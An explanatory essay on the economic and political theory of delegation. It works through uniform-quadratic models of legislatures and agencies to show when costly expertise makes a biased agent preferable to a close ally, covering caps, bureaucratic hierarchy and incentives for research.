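# When costly expertise overturns the ally principle in delegation

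## Delegation, discretion and the ally principle

The ally principle, from the economic and political theory of delegation, is the claim that someone who must hand a decision to another person does best to choose a person whose goals are close to her own, and should give him more freedom than she would give someone who disagrees with her. Most people find this obvious, and it is a theorem in the models that economists first built to study delegation. But those models rest on the strong assumption that whoever receives the decision already knows what he needs to know to make it well. If he has to spend his own time and effort to get that knowledge, the theorem can fail. A person who disagrees with her, or who cares more about the result, may then serve her better than a close ally who has no reason to find anything out.

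Suppose a legislature wants to limit an industrial pollutant. The right limit depends on how harmful the substance is, which the legislators do not know but the toxicologists at a regulatory agency do. The legislature can set the limit in the statute or let the agency choose it.

In the theory, the legislature is the *principal*, who holds authority and may delegate it, and the agency is the *agent*, who advises or decides on the principal's behalf. (The principal is "she" and the agent "he", except where they are institutions.) The agency's *expertise* is what it knows about the pollutant that the legislature does not. Its *discretion* is the set of limits it may choose without the legislature's consent. Suppose also that the agency's staff went into the work because they worry about public health, so they would always set a somewhat stricter limit than the legislators would given the same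 facts. The agency's *bias* is the distance between these two limits.

Bias concerns only which outcome the agent wants. His *policy motivation* is how strongly he cares about outcomes at all, and his *capacity* is his ability to carry out a chosen policy accurately. The standard model assumes that he cares enough to pick his favourite permitted policy and that he carries it out exactly.

Scott Gehlbach's textbook chapter *Delegation* (2013) describes the legislature's problem as a trade-off. An expert agency can fit policy to circumstances that legislators can't easily follow. But the agency may want something different, and its policy may then differ from the one the legislature wanted, which political scientists call *bureaucratic drift*. With a small model, we can calculate exactly how much drift is worth accepting for a given amount of expertise.

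### The uniform-quadratic model

Let θ be the strictness that would suit the legislature if it knew all the facts, on a scale from 0 for no restriction to 1 for an outright ban. Before anyone investigates, θ is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale. Let y be the strictness the rule imposes. The principal's loss is (y − θ)², so doubling the miss quadruples her loss. The agent's loss is (y − θ − b)², so he wants y = θ + b, where b is his bias. Both sides know b, but only the agent can learn θ. The principal cannot pay the agent for good decisions, so she can influence him only by choosing which decisions to permit.

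If the legislature acts alone, its expected loss from any fixed y is 1/12 + (y − 1/2)². The first term is the variance of θ, and the second is the added loss from choosing a y other than 1/2. The legislature does best at y = 1/2, where it still loses 1/12, or about 0.083, because it doesn't know θ.

If the legislature delegates the decision without restrictions, the agency sets y = θ + b and always misses the legislature's target by b, so the loss is b². Full delegation therefore beats acting alone when b² is below 1/12, or b is below about 0.289. Even an agency that wants every limit to be stricter by a quarter of the whole scale is worth trusting with the decision, though only just. At b = 0.25, the loss is 0.0625, three quarters of the loss from acting alone. At b = 0.1, it is 0.01, about an eighth of the loss from acting alone.

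The threshold rises with the principal's uncertainty. If the legislature knew that θ lay within an interval of width w, its expected loss from acting alone would be only w²/12, and full delegation would be worthwhile only for b below 0.289w. Halving the interval therefore halves the bias the legislature should accept. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, report this as a second standard prediction of the literature on legislative control, the "uncertainty principle" that delegation is worth more when the principal is less sure of the facts.

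### The best cap

The legislature can also delegate partially, by letting the agency set any limit up to some maximum strictness. Such caps are common. *Random Cap* (Jia 2026) lists spending limits, price caps, deficit ceilings and tariff bindings. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy 2026) applies the same model to a treasury facing a spending agency that prefers large budgets, where the cap is a fiscal rule.

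Call the cap c. The agency takes its favourite limit, θ + b, whenever the cap permits, which is whenever θ is at most c − b. In those cases the legislature loses b², just as before. When θ is higher than that, the agency goes as far as it can and sets y = c. What this does for the legislature depends on where θ lies:

- If θ is between c − b and c, the rule is still stricter than the legislature would like, but by less than b. The cap helps.
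- If θ is above c, the substance is so harmful that even the legislature would want a stricter rule than the cap allows. If θ is far enough above it, the cap does harm.

Adding up the three ranges of θ gives an expected loss of b²(c − b) + b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3. Now raise the cap slightly. In the band between c − b and c, where the rule was already too strict, the legislature's loss grows at the rate b². In the band above c, where the rule was too lax, its loss shrinks at the rate (1 − c)². The best cap is the one at which these rates are equal, so 1 − c = b and

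c = 1 − b.

Putting this back into the expected loss gives

b² − (4/3)b³.

Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, state a general condition that gives the same cap. The cap should be the decision the principal would make herself if she knew only that the agent had hit it. With a cap of 1 − b, the agency hits it whenever θ exceeds 1 − 2b, and the average value of θ above that point is 1 − b.

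For b = 0.1, the cap is 0.9. The agency chooses freely in four cases out of five, and the legislature's loss falls from 0.0100 to about 0.0087. For b = 0.25, the cap is 0.75 and constrains the agency half the time. The loss falls from 0.0625 to 0.0417, which is half of what the legislature would lose by acting alone. The cap removes a fraction 4b/3 of the loss from full delegation, so it helps the legislature more when the agency's preferences are further from its own.

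| Bias b | Loss, full delegation | Best cap | Loss, best cap | How often the cap constrains the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.90 | 0.0087 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.75 | 0.0417 | 50% |
| 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.70 | 0.0540 | 60% |
| 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.60 | 0.0747 | 80% |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.50 | 0.0833 | 100% |

The rows for 0.30 and 0.40 are worth a second look. Both biases are above 0.289, so the legislature would rather act alone than give the agency a free hand. With a cap in place it still prefers to delegate. Only at b = 0.5 does the agency's expertise become useless to it. The cap is then 1/2, the agency wants at least 1/2 in every case, and so it always picks the number that the legislature would have written into the statute anyway. (An agency that leans towards industry and wants laxer rules is the mirror image. The legislature gives it a floor of b where the zealous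 agency gets a cap of 1 − b, and the losses are the same.)

Ball and Gao credit the economist Bengt Holmström with the proof that an unbroken interval is best in this setting. A short argument shows why the legislature gains nothing by also forbidding some limits in the middle. Suppose it removes a stretch of width g from the limits that the agency would otherwise use. An agency whose favourite limit falls inside the stretch moves to the nearer end, which is lower in half the cases and higher in the other half. The legislature likes the downward moves and dislikes the upward ones, and the two effects cancel because θ is equally likely to lie anywhere. But the moves also scatter the decisions more widely, which adds g³/12 to the expected loss.

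That argument depends heavily on the uniform distribution of θ. Jia gives an example with b = 0.1 in which it fails. Suppose the legislature's ideal limit is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability. If it permits only those two limits, the agency picks the right one each time and the loss is zero. The best cap leaves a loss of 0.005, because it allows the agency to choose 0.5 when the right limit is 0.4, and the agency does so. Anesi and Seidmann find the same logic in the courtroom. A jury that dislikes deadlock may settle on a lesser charge when the evidence on the serious one is unclear. The judge rules out this compromise by instructing the jurors to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence. The exact form of the best rule therefore depends on the uniform distribution, and we should not expect real statutes to reproduce it.

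The model also requires *commitment*, meaning that the principal can bind herself now to a grant of discretion that she may later wish to withdraw. Suppose the agency, with b = 0.1, announces a limit of 0.6. The legislature can infer that θ is 0.5, and would then want to overrule the agency. An agency that expected this would choose differently, and the calculation above would no longer hold. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, describe one reason why the United States Congress may find its grants hard to take back. Overturning an agency's rule by statute requires the assent of the House, the Senate and the president. An agency can therefore choose the policy it likes best among those that cannot be changed without making one of the three worse off, and one of them will always block a reversal. This is only a rough substitute for commitment,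 since a House, a Senate and a president who all want the same thing can still take the power back.

### Two versions of the ally principle

Writers use the term "ally principle" for two claims that are easily confused. The first is that a principal choosing among several agents does best with the one whose goals are closest to hers. *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy* (Jo and Rothenberg, 2014) uses the term this way. The second is that a principal should give an agent who is already in place more discretion the closer his goals are to hers. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) uses the term in this sense. *Theories of Delegation in Political Science* (Bendor, Glazer and Hammond, 2000) summarizes the principle as "delegate to agents with similar goals", which fits either claim.

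A president choosing an agency head from a list of candidates faces the first question, while a legislature drafting a statute for an agency whose staff it cannot replace faces the second.

Both claims hold in the uniform-quadratic model. The principal's loss under the best cap is b² − (4/3)b³, and its slope in b is 2b(1 − 2b). The slope is positive for every bias between 0 and 1/2, so a more biased agent hurts her even after she adjusts the cap, and she picks the candidate with the smallest b. (Beyond 1/2 all candidates are equally useless to her.) Discretion also shrinks as bias grows. The agent uses limits from b, which he picks when θ is 0, up to the cap at 1 − b, a range of width 1 − 2b. This range covers the whole scale for a perfect ally, half of it at b = 0.25, and a single point at b = 0.5.

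Neither claim depends on the exact numbers. Ball and Gao work with a broader family of distributions and loss functions. They also report that when the agent already knows the facts, the principal wants his bias to be as small as possible and lowers the cap when his bias grows.

Even so, one claim can hold without the other, even in models where knowledge is still free. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, cites work by John Huber and Nolan McCarty on agencies with low capacity. In that work, the legislature gives *more* discretion to an agency that disagrees with it more, but would still prefer an ally if it could choose. Anesi and Seidmann find a milder divergence when θ in the model above takes a finite number of evenly spaced values. More bias still makes the principal worse off, but a small increase usually shifts every permitted decision slightly upward without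 shrinking the agent's set of options. The principal removes the highest option only at certain critical levels of bias.

Holmström posed the general problem in 1977 and developed it in *On The Theory of Delegation*, without focusing on a particular institution. Epstein and O'Halloran applied the reasoning to Congress. In their account, an informed agency makes policy within bounds set by legislators, who choose the bounds so that the marginal costs and benefits of delegating are equal, much as the best cap above balances rules that are too strict against rules that are too lax. When the agency's goals move away from those of Congress, the costs rise and legislators tighten the bounds.

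One would then expect Congress to delegate less when the other party holds the presidency, and Epstein and O'Halloran found that it did in records of important postwar legislation. Jo's review of this research is more cautious. Nobody has a good direct measure of what agencies want, so most studies use divided government as a stand-in, and their results conflict. Craig Volden's study of state welfare programmes from 1935 to 1996, for instance, found no link between divided government and delegation. Such data also record how much authority a legislature gives the executive it happens to face, which bears on the second version of the principle. They provide very little evidence about the first, because the legislature in these studies is not choosing among agents.

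In their 2001 review of the field, Bendor, Glazer and Hammond already treated the ally principle as one that rational principals use under some conditions but not others. Jonathan Bendor and Adam Meirowitz later worked out those conditions in general form. According to Jo, the principle holds in their models when the agents are fully informed and differ only in their goals.

The "fully informed" condition matters most from here on. In the model above, the agency has its knowledge at no cost. The loss b² − (4/3)b³ contains no term for the toxicologists' salaries or the months of testing, and the agency knows θ equally well whether the cap is tight or loose. Ball and Gao observe that many real agents start out as ignorant as their principals: managers have to gather information about how their employees perform, and policy advisers have to do research. Such agents have *endogenous expertise*,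 knowledge that an agent has only if he chooses to bear the cost of acquiring it. An agent with little say in the decision has little reason to bear that cost.

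## When the closest agent is the best choice

In *Delegating to Enemies*, Gersen and Vermeule (2012) state the ally principle with the proviso "all else equal", and they observe that it fails in many cases in history and institutional practice. Costly learning is one reason all else may not be equal. Several others can make the principle fail even when learning is costless.

In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) examined the family of models in which outcomes are points on a line or in a space and each person wants an outcome near their favourite point. They complained that earlier authors had rarely gone beyond a core set of standard assumptions, and so did not understand what each assumption contributed. Sigelman (2004), in *Notes from the Editor*, describes their answer as a nested family of models that helps identify which conditions produce which results.

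### Why distance is enough for an informed agent

In the standard set-up, the outcome is x = y + ε, where y is the policy and ε is a shock that only the agent can see. The pollutant model has this form if x measures how much stricter the rule is than the legislature would like, so that ε = −θ. The principal wants x = 0 and the agent wants x = b.

An agent who sees ε sets y = b − ε. This cancels the shock, so the outcome is always b, at distance |b| from the principal's ideal. She therefore wants the agent with the smallest |b| under any loss that rises with distance, squared or not.

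Squared losses make the principal *risk-averse*, so she would rather miss by 0.2 for certain than toss a coin between missing by 0 and missing by 0.4. Bendor and Meirowitz found that surprisingly few results in the literature depend on risk aversion. The choice between full delegation and acting alone is one example. In the pollutant model with squared losses, the legislature prefers full delegation when b is below 0.289. The threshold falls to 0.25 if its loss is the distance, which makes it indifferent to the coin toss, and to 0.222 if its loss is the square root of the distance, which makes it prefer the coin toss. The principal prefers an outcome at her ideal point to any gamble around it, so delegating to an informed agent who is close enough is always better than acting alone.

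According to Bendor and Meirowitz, many more results depend on the assumption that every policy is equally uncertain, which had received little attention. Suppose instead that one limit has been in force for years, and everyone knows it gives an outcome 0.1 stricter than the legislature's ideal. The legislature can keep this limit and lose only 0.01, so it will now hand the decision to an informed agency only if b is below 0.1. Making the effects of untried limits twice as uncertain doesn't change this threshold, so the uncertainty principle fails.

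The argument for choosing the closest agent still holds when policy has several dimensions, but "closest" must then mean closest by the principal's own weights. Suppose a regulator chooses both a limit and a deadline, and the legislature puts a quarter as much weight on squared misses in the deadline as on those in the limit. The legislature is then better off with a candidate who differs from it by 0.4 on the deadline, a loss of 0.04, than with one who differs by 0.3 on the limit, a loss of 0.09. Extra dimensions can also make a distant agent more useful. With a single dimension, an agent with a bias above 1/2 is useless to the principal. Anesi and Seidmann report a two-dimensional model by Koessler and Martimort in which the agent's bias differs between the dimensions. The principal can then use one dimension to discipline the other, and the agent still responds to every change in the facts,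 however large its bias.

### Four conditions

The argument for choosing the closest agent relied on the following conditions:

- The candidates differ only in their goals.
- Each candidate knows everything relevant to the decision.
- One person decides inside the agency.
- The agent can fully offset the state, meaning that whatever the facts are, some available policy gives him exactly the outcome he wants.

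A *perfect* ally is a safer choice than these conditions suggest. If an agent shares the principal's goals exactly, decides alone, and has the same knowledge and options as his rivals, he will do what she would have done in his place, and no rival can do better for her in a one-off decision. But most real choices are between imperfect allies, and for those the conditions matter a great deal.

**Candidates who differ in more than goals.** According to Jo, Bendor and Meirowitz found that the principle fails when agents differ in capacity. Differences in knowledge have a similar effect. Anesi and Seidmann note that Bendor and Meirowitz treat an amateur as an agent who has some chance of not observing the state. Let q be the chance that he does observe it. In the pollutant model with full delegation, the legislature's expected loss is then

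b² + (1 − q)/12.

The legislature should choose a fully informed agency with a bias of 0.2 over a perfect ally who learns the facts half the time. The legislature's expected loss is 0.042 with the ally and 0.040 with the biased agency, or 0.029 if it sets the best cap on that agency.

A less knowledgeable agent is sometimes better, though. Anesi and Seidmann study a different sort of amateur, who cannot tell certain states apart. They show that for intermediate biases the principal strictly prefers some amateur of this kind to an expert with the same bias. They credit Ivanov with a related result for the continuous model.

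For example, suppose an agency has b = 0.25 and its tests reveal only whether θ is above or below 1/2. The legislature permits two limits, 0.25 and 0.75. After a low result, the agency expects θ to be 0.25 and would like a limit of 0.5. The two permitted limits are equally far from that, so it is willing to take the lower one. After a high result, it takes the higher one. The legislature's expected loss is 1/48, or about 0.021. That is half its loss with a fully informed agency of the same bias under the best cap, and less than its loss with a fully informed agency whose bias is only 0.2. The crude tests help because they don't reveal the borderline cases in which the agency would want to set a higher limit.

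The ally principle still holds when candidates have imperfect knowledge, provided every policy is equally uncertain and losses are squared. Equally ignorant candidates all add the same amount to the principal's loss, so she still wants the one with the smallest bias. The principle can fail when some policies are more predictable than others.

In this example, the old limit again has a known outcome of 0.1, while any new limit has an uncertain effect, with variance 0.04, that neither candidate can foresee. One candidate wants an outcome of −0.15, slightly laxer than the legislature wants, and the other wants 0.25.

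The lax candidate would lose 0.0625 by keeping the old limit and 0.04 by setting a new one aimed at his own ideal, so he replaces it, and the legislature loses 0.15² + 0.04 = 0.0625. The strict candidate would lose only 0.0225 by keeping the old limit, so he keeps it, and the legislature loses 0.01. The legislature therefore loses about six times as much with the lax candidate, even though his ideal is closer to its own. If both candidates could foresee the shock, the legislature would do better with the lax candidate, losing 0.0225 instead of the 0.0625 it would lose with the strict one.

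Anesi and Seidmann cite Sean Gailmard's observation that agencies such as the US Federal Trade Commission can typically make only up-or-down choices. Such choices cannot fully offset the state of the world. Suppose a regulator must either approve a product, for an outcome of −0.3, or ban it, for an outcome of 0.2. The legislature wants 0, so it prefers the ban. A regulator who wants −0.1 is 0.2 away from approval and 0.3 away from the ban, so he approves. A regulator who wants 0.3 bans the product. The second regulator is three times as far from the legislature, but he makes the choice it wanted. In mirror-image cases, only the closer regulator would do so. The legislature should therefore prefer the distant regulator only if it expects mostly cases of the first kind.

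The standard models also assume that the state is a single piece of information. Callander points out in *A Theory of Policy Expertise* that this assumption, together with a restriction on how policies can produce outcomes, lets a layperson become an expert after hearing one recommendation. That is how the legislature in the pollutant model could work out θ from the agency's announced limit. When expertise is more complex, a principal who sees one decision still can't tell what would have happened under another.

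### An agency with a boss and a subordinate

Real agencies consist of many people, and their heads can't supervise everything. In Jo's model, each agency has a boss and a subordinate, who both know the state. The subordinate sets an initial policy. The boss can accept it, or spend a fixed amount of time and effort to replace it with his own favourite.

Because of this cost, the boss tolerates any outcome within some distance t of his ideal, where t is the square root of the cost if losses are squared. If the subordinate's ideal is within t of the boss's, the subordinate chooses it and the boss lets it stand. If it is further away, the subordinate goes as far in his own direction as the boss will tolerate, so the outcome is exactly t from the boss's ideal.

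Let t = 0.3 and put the principal's ideal at 0. She can choose between two agencies:

| Agency | Boss wants | Subordinate wants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Non-allies | −0.30 | 0.40 | 0 |

The second agency gives the principal exactly the outcome she wants, even though its boss and subordinate are both further from her than their counterparts in the first. The two want to move the outcome in opposite directions, and the cost of overruling happens to leave it at her ideal point. In the first agency, the boss and subordinate are close enough to each other that the subordinate gets the outcome he wants.

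This result depends on Jo's assumption that nobody in any agency shares the principal's ideal exactly. A subordinate who did share it, working under a boss within t of him, would also produce an outcome of 0.

Often, however, the principal cannot choose the staff. Suppose she is stuck with the subordinate at 0.4 and can choose only the boss. A boss who agrees with her completely allows an outcome of 0.3, while a boss at −0.3 brings the outcome back to 0. Jo calls it overshooting when the principal offsets an entrenched staff by appointing someone more extreme than herself on the other side.

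If the principal could also set the cost of overruling, she would never reduce it to zero. When the boss's preferences lie on one side of hers and the subordinate's on the other, she can always find a cost that produces her ideal outcome. Jo suggests this helps explain why ineffective bureaucratic structures persist. When two principals, such as a president and a Senate, bargain over an agency head, they take the existing structure into account. Any later change in the head's control over the staff would move policy, so one of them would resist it.

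The model also implies that divided government is a poor test of the ally principle. Suppose the president acts as the boss and wants 0.3, the civil servants want −0.5, and t is again 0.3. The agency then produces 0. A legislature at 0 disagrees with the president but would still delegate. A legislature at 0.3 agrees with the president but would rather act alone, because the agency would miss its ideal by 0.3, just above the pollutant model's threshold of 0.289. If agencies work like this, we would expect such tests to give conflicting results, as they have.

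In one extension of Jo's model, the boss notices the subordinate's choice only with probability r. When losses equal distances and the gap between the two is greater than t/(1 − r), the subordinate chooses his own ideal and hopes the boss won't notice. With t = 0.3 and r = 0.5, the non-allied agency's gap of 0.7 exceeds this threshold. The outcome is then −0.3 half the time and 0.4 the other half, and the principal does better with the allies. The non-allied agency keeps its advantage only if the boss notices at least 57% of the time, so closer monitoring inside the agency can make non-allies more attractive.

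In another extension, larger changes to the policy are harder for the boss to make. The subordinate then gets exactly what he wants by exaggerating. Suppose the boss's best response is to move the policy halfway to his own ideal of −0.3. A subordinate who wants 0.4 proposes 1.1, and the boss pulls it back to 0.4. The principal should therefore choose the closest subordinate and needn't care who the boss is. Jo counts this as a failure of the ally principle, but it is a mild one, since the closest subordinate is still the right choice.

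A last extension gives the subordinate some information that the boss lacks. Bosses and subordinates with similar goals can then share information better, which makes policy more predictable. Even so, the principal sometimes prefers a less predictable agency of non-allies because its average outcome is closer to her ideal. Jo and Rothenberg conclude that hierarchy alone is enough to undercut the ally principle. They add that hierarchy matters for how researchers measure an agency's preferences, since the same people can produce different policies under different structures.

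### When more bias does not mean less discretion

In Jo's model, the closest agency can be the wrong choice. Anesi and Seidmann's finite-state model instead weakens the link between bias and discretion, as a three-state example shows.

Suppose the right budget for a project is 0, 50 or 100 million dollars, with equal probability. The treasury doesn't know which, but the spending agency does, and always wants b million more. The treasury decides which budgets the agency may choose from. If b is at most 25, the treasury can allow all three, and the agency will pick the right one every time. For example, if b is 20 and the right budget is 0, the agency wants 20, which is closer to 0 than to 50.

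For a larger bias, that menu fails because the agency would take 50 when it should take 0. The treasury does better to move the options:

1. Let the lowest budget be a. The agency will accept it when the right budget is 0 if the next option is at least as far from b, so the treasury sets that option at 2b − a.
2. When the right budget is 50, the agency wants 50 + b. The same reasoning puts the highest option at 100 + a.
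3. The treasury now misses by a, 2b − a − 50 and a in the three states. The sum of the squares is smallest at a = (2b − 50)/3.

In the table below, the typical miss is the root-mean-square distance from the right budget, and the spread is the standard deviation of the budgets the agency chooses.

| Bias (millions) | Permitted budgets | Typical miss | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0, 50, 100 | 0 | 40.8 |
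| 30 | 3.3, 56.7, 103.3 | 4.7 | 40.9 |
| 40 | 10, 70, 110 | 14.1 | 41.1 |
| 60 | 30, 90 | 29.4 | 28.3 |

When the bias rises from 30 to 40, the agency keeps three options and the spread of its choices increases slightly. Neither menu contains the other, so we can't say that the treasury has taken options away. The treasury drops the highest budget only when the bias reaches 50.

The menus also contain some strange options, such as giving an agency with a bias of 30 a budget of 103.3 million when the right budget is 100 million. Making the top option this generous stops the agency from settling on it too early. Anesi and Seidmann suggest that academic tenure may work similarly, with a university requiring overly generous terms for good candidates so that a dean will be willing to dismiss bad ones.

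The treasury would still prefer a less biased agency, because it could offer an agency with a bias of 30 the menu designed for a bias of 40. The less biased agency would strictly prefer the lower option in the states where the more biased one was indifferent, so the treasury could reduce the lowest budget towards 0 without changing the agency's behaviour. The rise in spread is small, and in this range of biases it occurs only when the number of states is odd. As the number of states grows, the best menu approaches the ordinary cap. This breakdown therefore damages the ally principle much less than Jo's does.

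### Repeated dealings and the cost of specialising

Bendor and Meirowitz use their theory to relate commitment, monitoring, multiple principals and specialization costs to observed delegation. Commitment can matter a lot when a principal deals with the same agents repeatedly. In *Embracing the Enemy*, Delgado-Vega and Schneider (2024) consider a principal whose ideal lies between those of two agents but closer to one of them, the "friend". The principal can raise or lower each agent's chance of taking charge but can't exclude either. Both agents value power for its own sake, and everyone knows all the facts.

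In a single round, the principal should back the friend as strongly as she can, since whoever takes charge will choose his own favourite policy. In repeated play she also starts by backing the friend, but the ally principle is a poor guide to the rest of the relationship. Once the enemy has taken charge by chance, she can offer to support him in future if he moderates his policy now, and she then backs him persistently. If the friend shares her goals exactly, she gives up little, because he will choose her ideal policy whenever he leads, even without a reward. The closer she is to the friend, therefore, the more she wants to support the enemy. But the enemy may not believe her offer, since she will later be tempted to return to the friend.

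Specialization costs return us to the case where agents must incur a cost to learn. If the principal could learn θ herself at a cost k, she would compare k with the loss from using a biased expert. Under full delegation that loss is b², so she would use the expert when b² is less than k. The expert's goals would still be the only thing about him that affected her choice.

In the expression b² + (1 − q)/12, the chance q that the agent learns the facts was fixed. But if learning is costly for him, he chooses q based on what he stands to gain from a better-informed decision. Two candidates who at first differ only in their goals may then also differ in their knowledge by the time they decide.

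## How the cost of learning can change which agent is best

Suppose now that the agency in the pollutant model starts out knowing no more than the legislature. It can find θ by running tests, but these take staff time and postpone other work. The agency alone bears this cost, c, which is measured in the same units as its loss from a badly chosen limit. The legal scholar Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, thinks many officials are in roughly this position, because they bear most of the cost of research while the benefits of a better decision go mainly to other people. He borrows an example from the economist Gordon Tullock, in which a judge can dispose of a difficult case quickly or spend much of his own time getting it right.

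It is hard for the legislature to pay the agency for good research, because legislators often can't tell how hard an agency looked or how good its decision was, and civil service pay rules leave little room for bonuses. Without such payment, the agency will run the tests only if it cares enough about the limit itself. The calculation below illustrates how bias can affect whether it runs them. It uses the same uniform distribution and squared losses as before, and its exact numbers depend on them.

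### Discretion with and without conditions

Suppose first that the legislature lets the agency choose y freely, whether or not it runs the tests. An agency that skips them sets y = 1/2 + b, its best guess at its own ideal, and its expected loss is 1/12. An agency that runs them sets y = θ + b, and its only loss is c. The tests are therefore worth 1/12 to every agency, whatever its bias.

If c is below 1/12, every agency learns and the legislature loses b². If c is above 1/12, no agency learns and the legislature loses 1/12 + b². In both cases the legislature does best with the agency with the smallest b, so costly learning alone doesn't overturn the ally principle.

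Now suppose the legislature hands over the decision only to an agency that has completed the tests, and otherwise sets the limit itself at 1/2. An agency that skips the tests must live with a limit that is, on average, b below the one it wants. Its expected loss is 1/12 + b², so it runs the tests if

c ≤ 1/12 + b².

Bias now gives the agency a reason to learn, because learning is the only way to escape the legislature's choice. When c is below 1/12, everyone still learns and the perfect ally is best. When c is between 1/12 and 1/6, a perfect ally never learns, and the best agency is the least biased one that does:

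b = √(c − 1/12).

The legislature then loses b², which equals c − 1/12. When c is above 1/6, any agency willing to learn has a bias above 0.289, so the legislature would rather act alone.

When c = 0.10, a perfect ally won't run the tests, because they are worth only 0.083 to him. The legislature's loss is then 0.083, the same as without him. An agency with a bias of about 0.129 is just willing to run them, which cuts the legislature's loss to 0.017, a fifth as much. Any agency with a bias between 0.129 and 0.289 serves the legislature better than the perfect ally, but one with a bias of 0.12 doesn't, because it won't run the tests either.

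The legislature can easily carry out its threat to set the limit at 1/2, since 1/2 is its best choice when nobody knows θ. Its promise to leave an informed agency alone is harder to keep, because it may want to take the decision back once the tests are done.

Differences of opinion can have a similar effect to differences in goals. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) shows that a principal who leans towards some action should hire an agent who leans the same way but less strongly, because such an agent will gather more information.

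### When effort is a matter of degree

The all-or-nothing cost makes the biased agency look better than it otherwise might. Suppose instead that the agency chooses how hard to look, and therefore its chance q of finding θ, with each further increase in q costing more than the last. Finding θ is still worth 1/12 + b² to the agency. When the agency succeeds, the legislature's loss falls from 1/12 to b², so its expected saving is

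q × (1/12 − b²).

A small bias raises the agency's stake in finding θ by some percentage and lowers the legislature's saving from each success by the same percentage. The bias therefore helps only if q rises more than in proportion to the stake. If the cost of effort is proportional to q², then q rises exactly in proportion, and the perfect ally is still the best choice. (A small bias does almost no harm in this case.)

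If the cost is proportional to q^1.5 instead, q rises with the square of the stake, and the best bias is 1/6. If a perfect ally would find θ 40% of the time, an agency with this bias would find it 71% of the time, and the legislature's loss would fall from 0.050 to 0.044. This is a much smaller gain than in the all-or-nothing case. The argument for a biased agent therefore depends on how strongly effort responds to the agent's stake.

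### An ally who cares more

So far the agency has cared exactly as much about a given miss as the legislature does. Let its loss now be m(y − θ − b)², where m measures its policy motivation. If the agency gets discretion only after learning, it runs the tests when m(1/12 + b²) is at least c. With c = 0.10, the least biased agency willing to learn is as follows:

| Policy motivation m | Smallest bias at which the agency learns | Legislature's loss |
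|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.289 | 0.083 |
| 0.8 | 0.204 | 0.042 |
| 1.0 | 0.129 | 0.017 |
| 1.1 | 0.087 | 0.008 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

A perfect ally with m of at least 1.2 runs the tests, sets y = θ, and leaves the legislature with no loss. He would do so even if the legislature gave him a free hand from the start, because without running the tests, he and the legislature would both choose a limit of 1/2.

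Bias is therefore a second-best substitute for policy motivation. Both make an agent more willing to learn, but bias also moves the final decision away from what the principal wants, so she should accept it only if she can't find an ally who cares enough about policy. Policy motivation encourages learning even when discretion is unconditional, because it makes every miss matter more to the agent, whereas bias encourages learning only when an agent who doesn't learn would have to accept someone else's choice.

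The agent learns whenever c/m is low enough, so an ally able enough to run the tests at low cost is as good as one who cares a lot. Stephenson likewise argues that, in selecting officials, what matters is the cost of research relative to its benefit for the person doing it. He also warns that the most public-spirited candidates may not be the most able, and that those who could learn at the lowest cost often have different goals from the principal's. The Chinese Communists called this last problem "red versus expert".

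At the other extreme, some agents don't care about outcomes. The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty call these agents slackers and those who do care zealots. King (2026), in *Motivation and information in foreign aid*, describes self-interested donors and leaders who care only about inputs such as spending levels and contracts. They want no information about policy, so giving them more discretion wouldn't lead them to look for any.

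In the pollutant model, the principal and the agent both need to know only one fact, θ. But when they need different facts, an agent who cares strongly about outcomes may investigate the wrong ones. King's paternalistic donors, for example, want to know which policies produce which results, but they judge the results by their own standards and have no interest in learning what the citizens want.

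### Making a reluctant ally learn

The legislature can also keep the perfect ally and make him worse off if he does no research. Stephenson divides the incentive to do research into the *default payoff*, which the agent expects if he does no research, and the *research payoff*, which he expects if he does. The agent does research if the difference exceeds the cost, so a principal can encourage research by lowering the default payoff or raising the research payoff.

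With m back at 1 and c at 0.10, suppose the statute sets the limit at 0.37 if the agency skips the tests. A perfect ally would then expect a loss of just over 0.10 from skipping them, so he runs them, and the legislature loses nothing. But if he did skip them, the legislature would rather set the limit at 1/2, and an ally who expected it to do so would skip the tests. A biased agency already dislikes a limit of 1/2, so the legislature can motivate it without threatening anything the legislature wouldn't want to carry out.

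Stephenson adds that harsh defaults may not motivate an agent who can preserve the status quo by doing nothing. The principal can then strengthen the agent's incentive only by making research more rewarding, for instance by giving more discretion to agents who do more research. This suggests another possible reason why expert agencies have broad powers. Legislators may choose agencies for their existing expertise, but delegation may also have led the agencies to acquire it.

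When the legislature can't tell whether the agency ran the tests, it can forbid the compromise that an uninformed agency would choose. Suppose it bans only the limits between 0.36 and 0.64. A perfect ally who skips the tests must pick 0.36 or 0.64, and his expected loss is 0.103. If he runs them, his expected loss is only 0.002, because the ban affects him only when θ falls inside the gap. Running the tests therefore reduces his expected loss by 0.101, just enough to cover their cost of 0.10. The legislature's expected loss is also 0.002, about a ninth of what it would be with the biased agency.

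When expertise was free, a gap like this only scattered the decisions more widely, but here it is the reason the agency has any expertise. Stephenson credits the economist Dezsö Szalay with the idea and gives two examples. A jury may deliberate more carefully if it must choose between conviction for a serious felony and acquittal, with no lesser charge available. A regulator who must either ban a product or leave it alone has more reason to find out how dangerous it is. But the restriction does harm if the compromise turns out to be the right answer or the research fails. The principal must also resist allowing the compromise afterwards.

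The biased agent is therefore best only under fairly narrow conditions. The principal can do better if she can find a sufficiently motivated ally or commit to a suitable restriction on an ordinary one.

Other restrictions, such as the cap from the original model, discourage research because they stop the agent from using what he learns. When expertise is free, the best cap for an agency with a bias of 0.129 is 0.871. If the legislature imposed this cap when c is 0.10, the tests would be worth only 0.094 to the agency, so it wouldn't run them, and the legislature's loss would go back up from 0.017 to 0.083. The legislature can still gain slightly by pairing a much looser cap, near 1, with a slightly more biased agency, which lowers its loss from 0.0167 to 0.0159.

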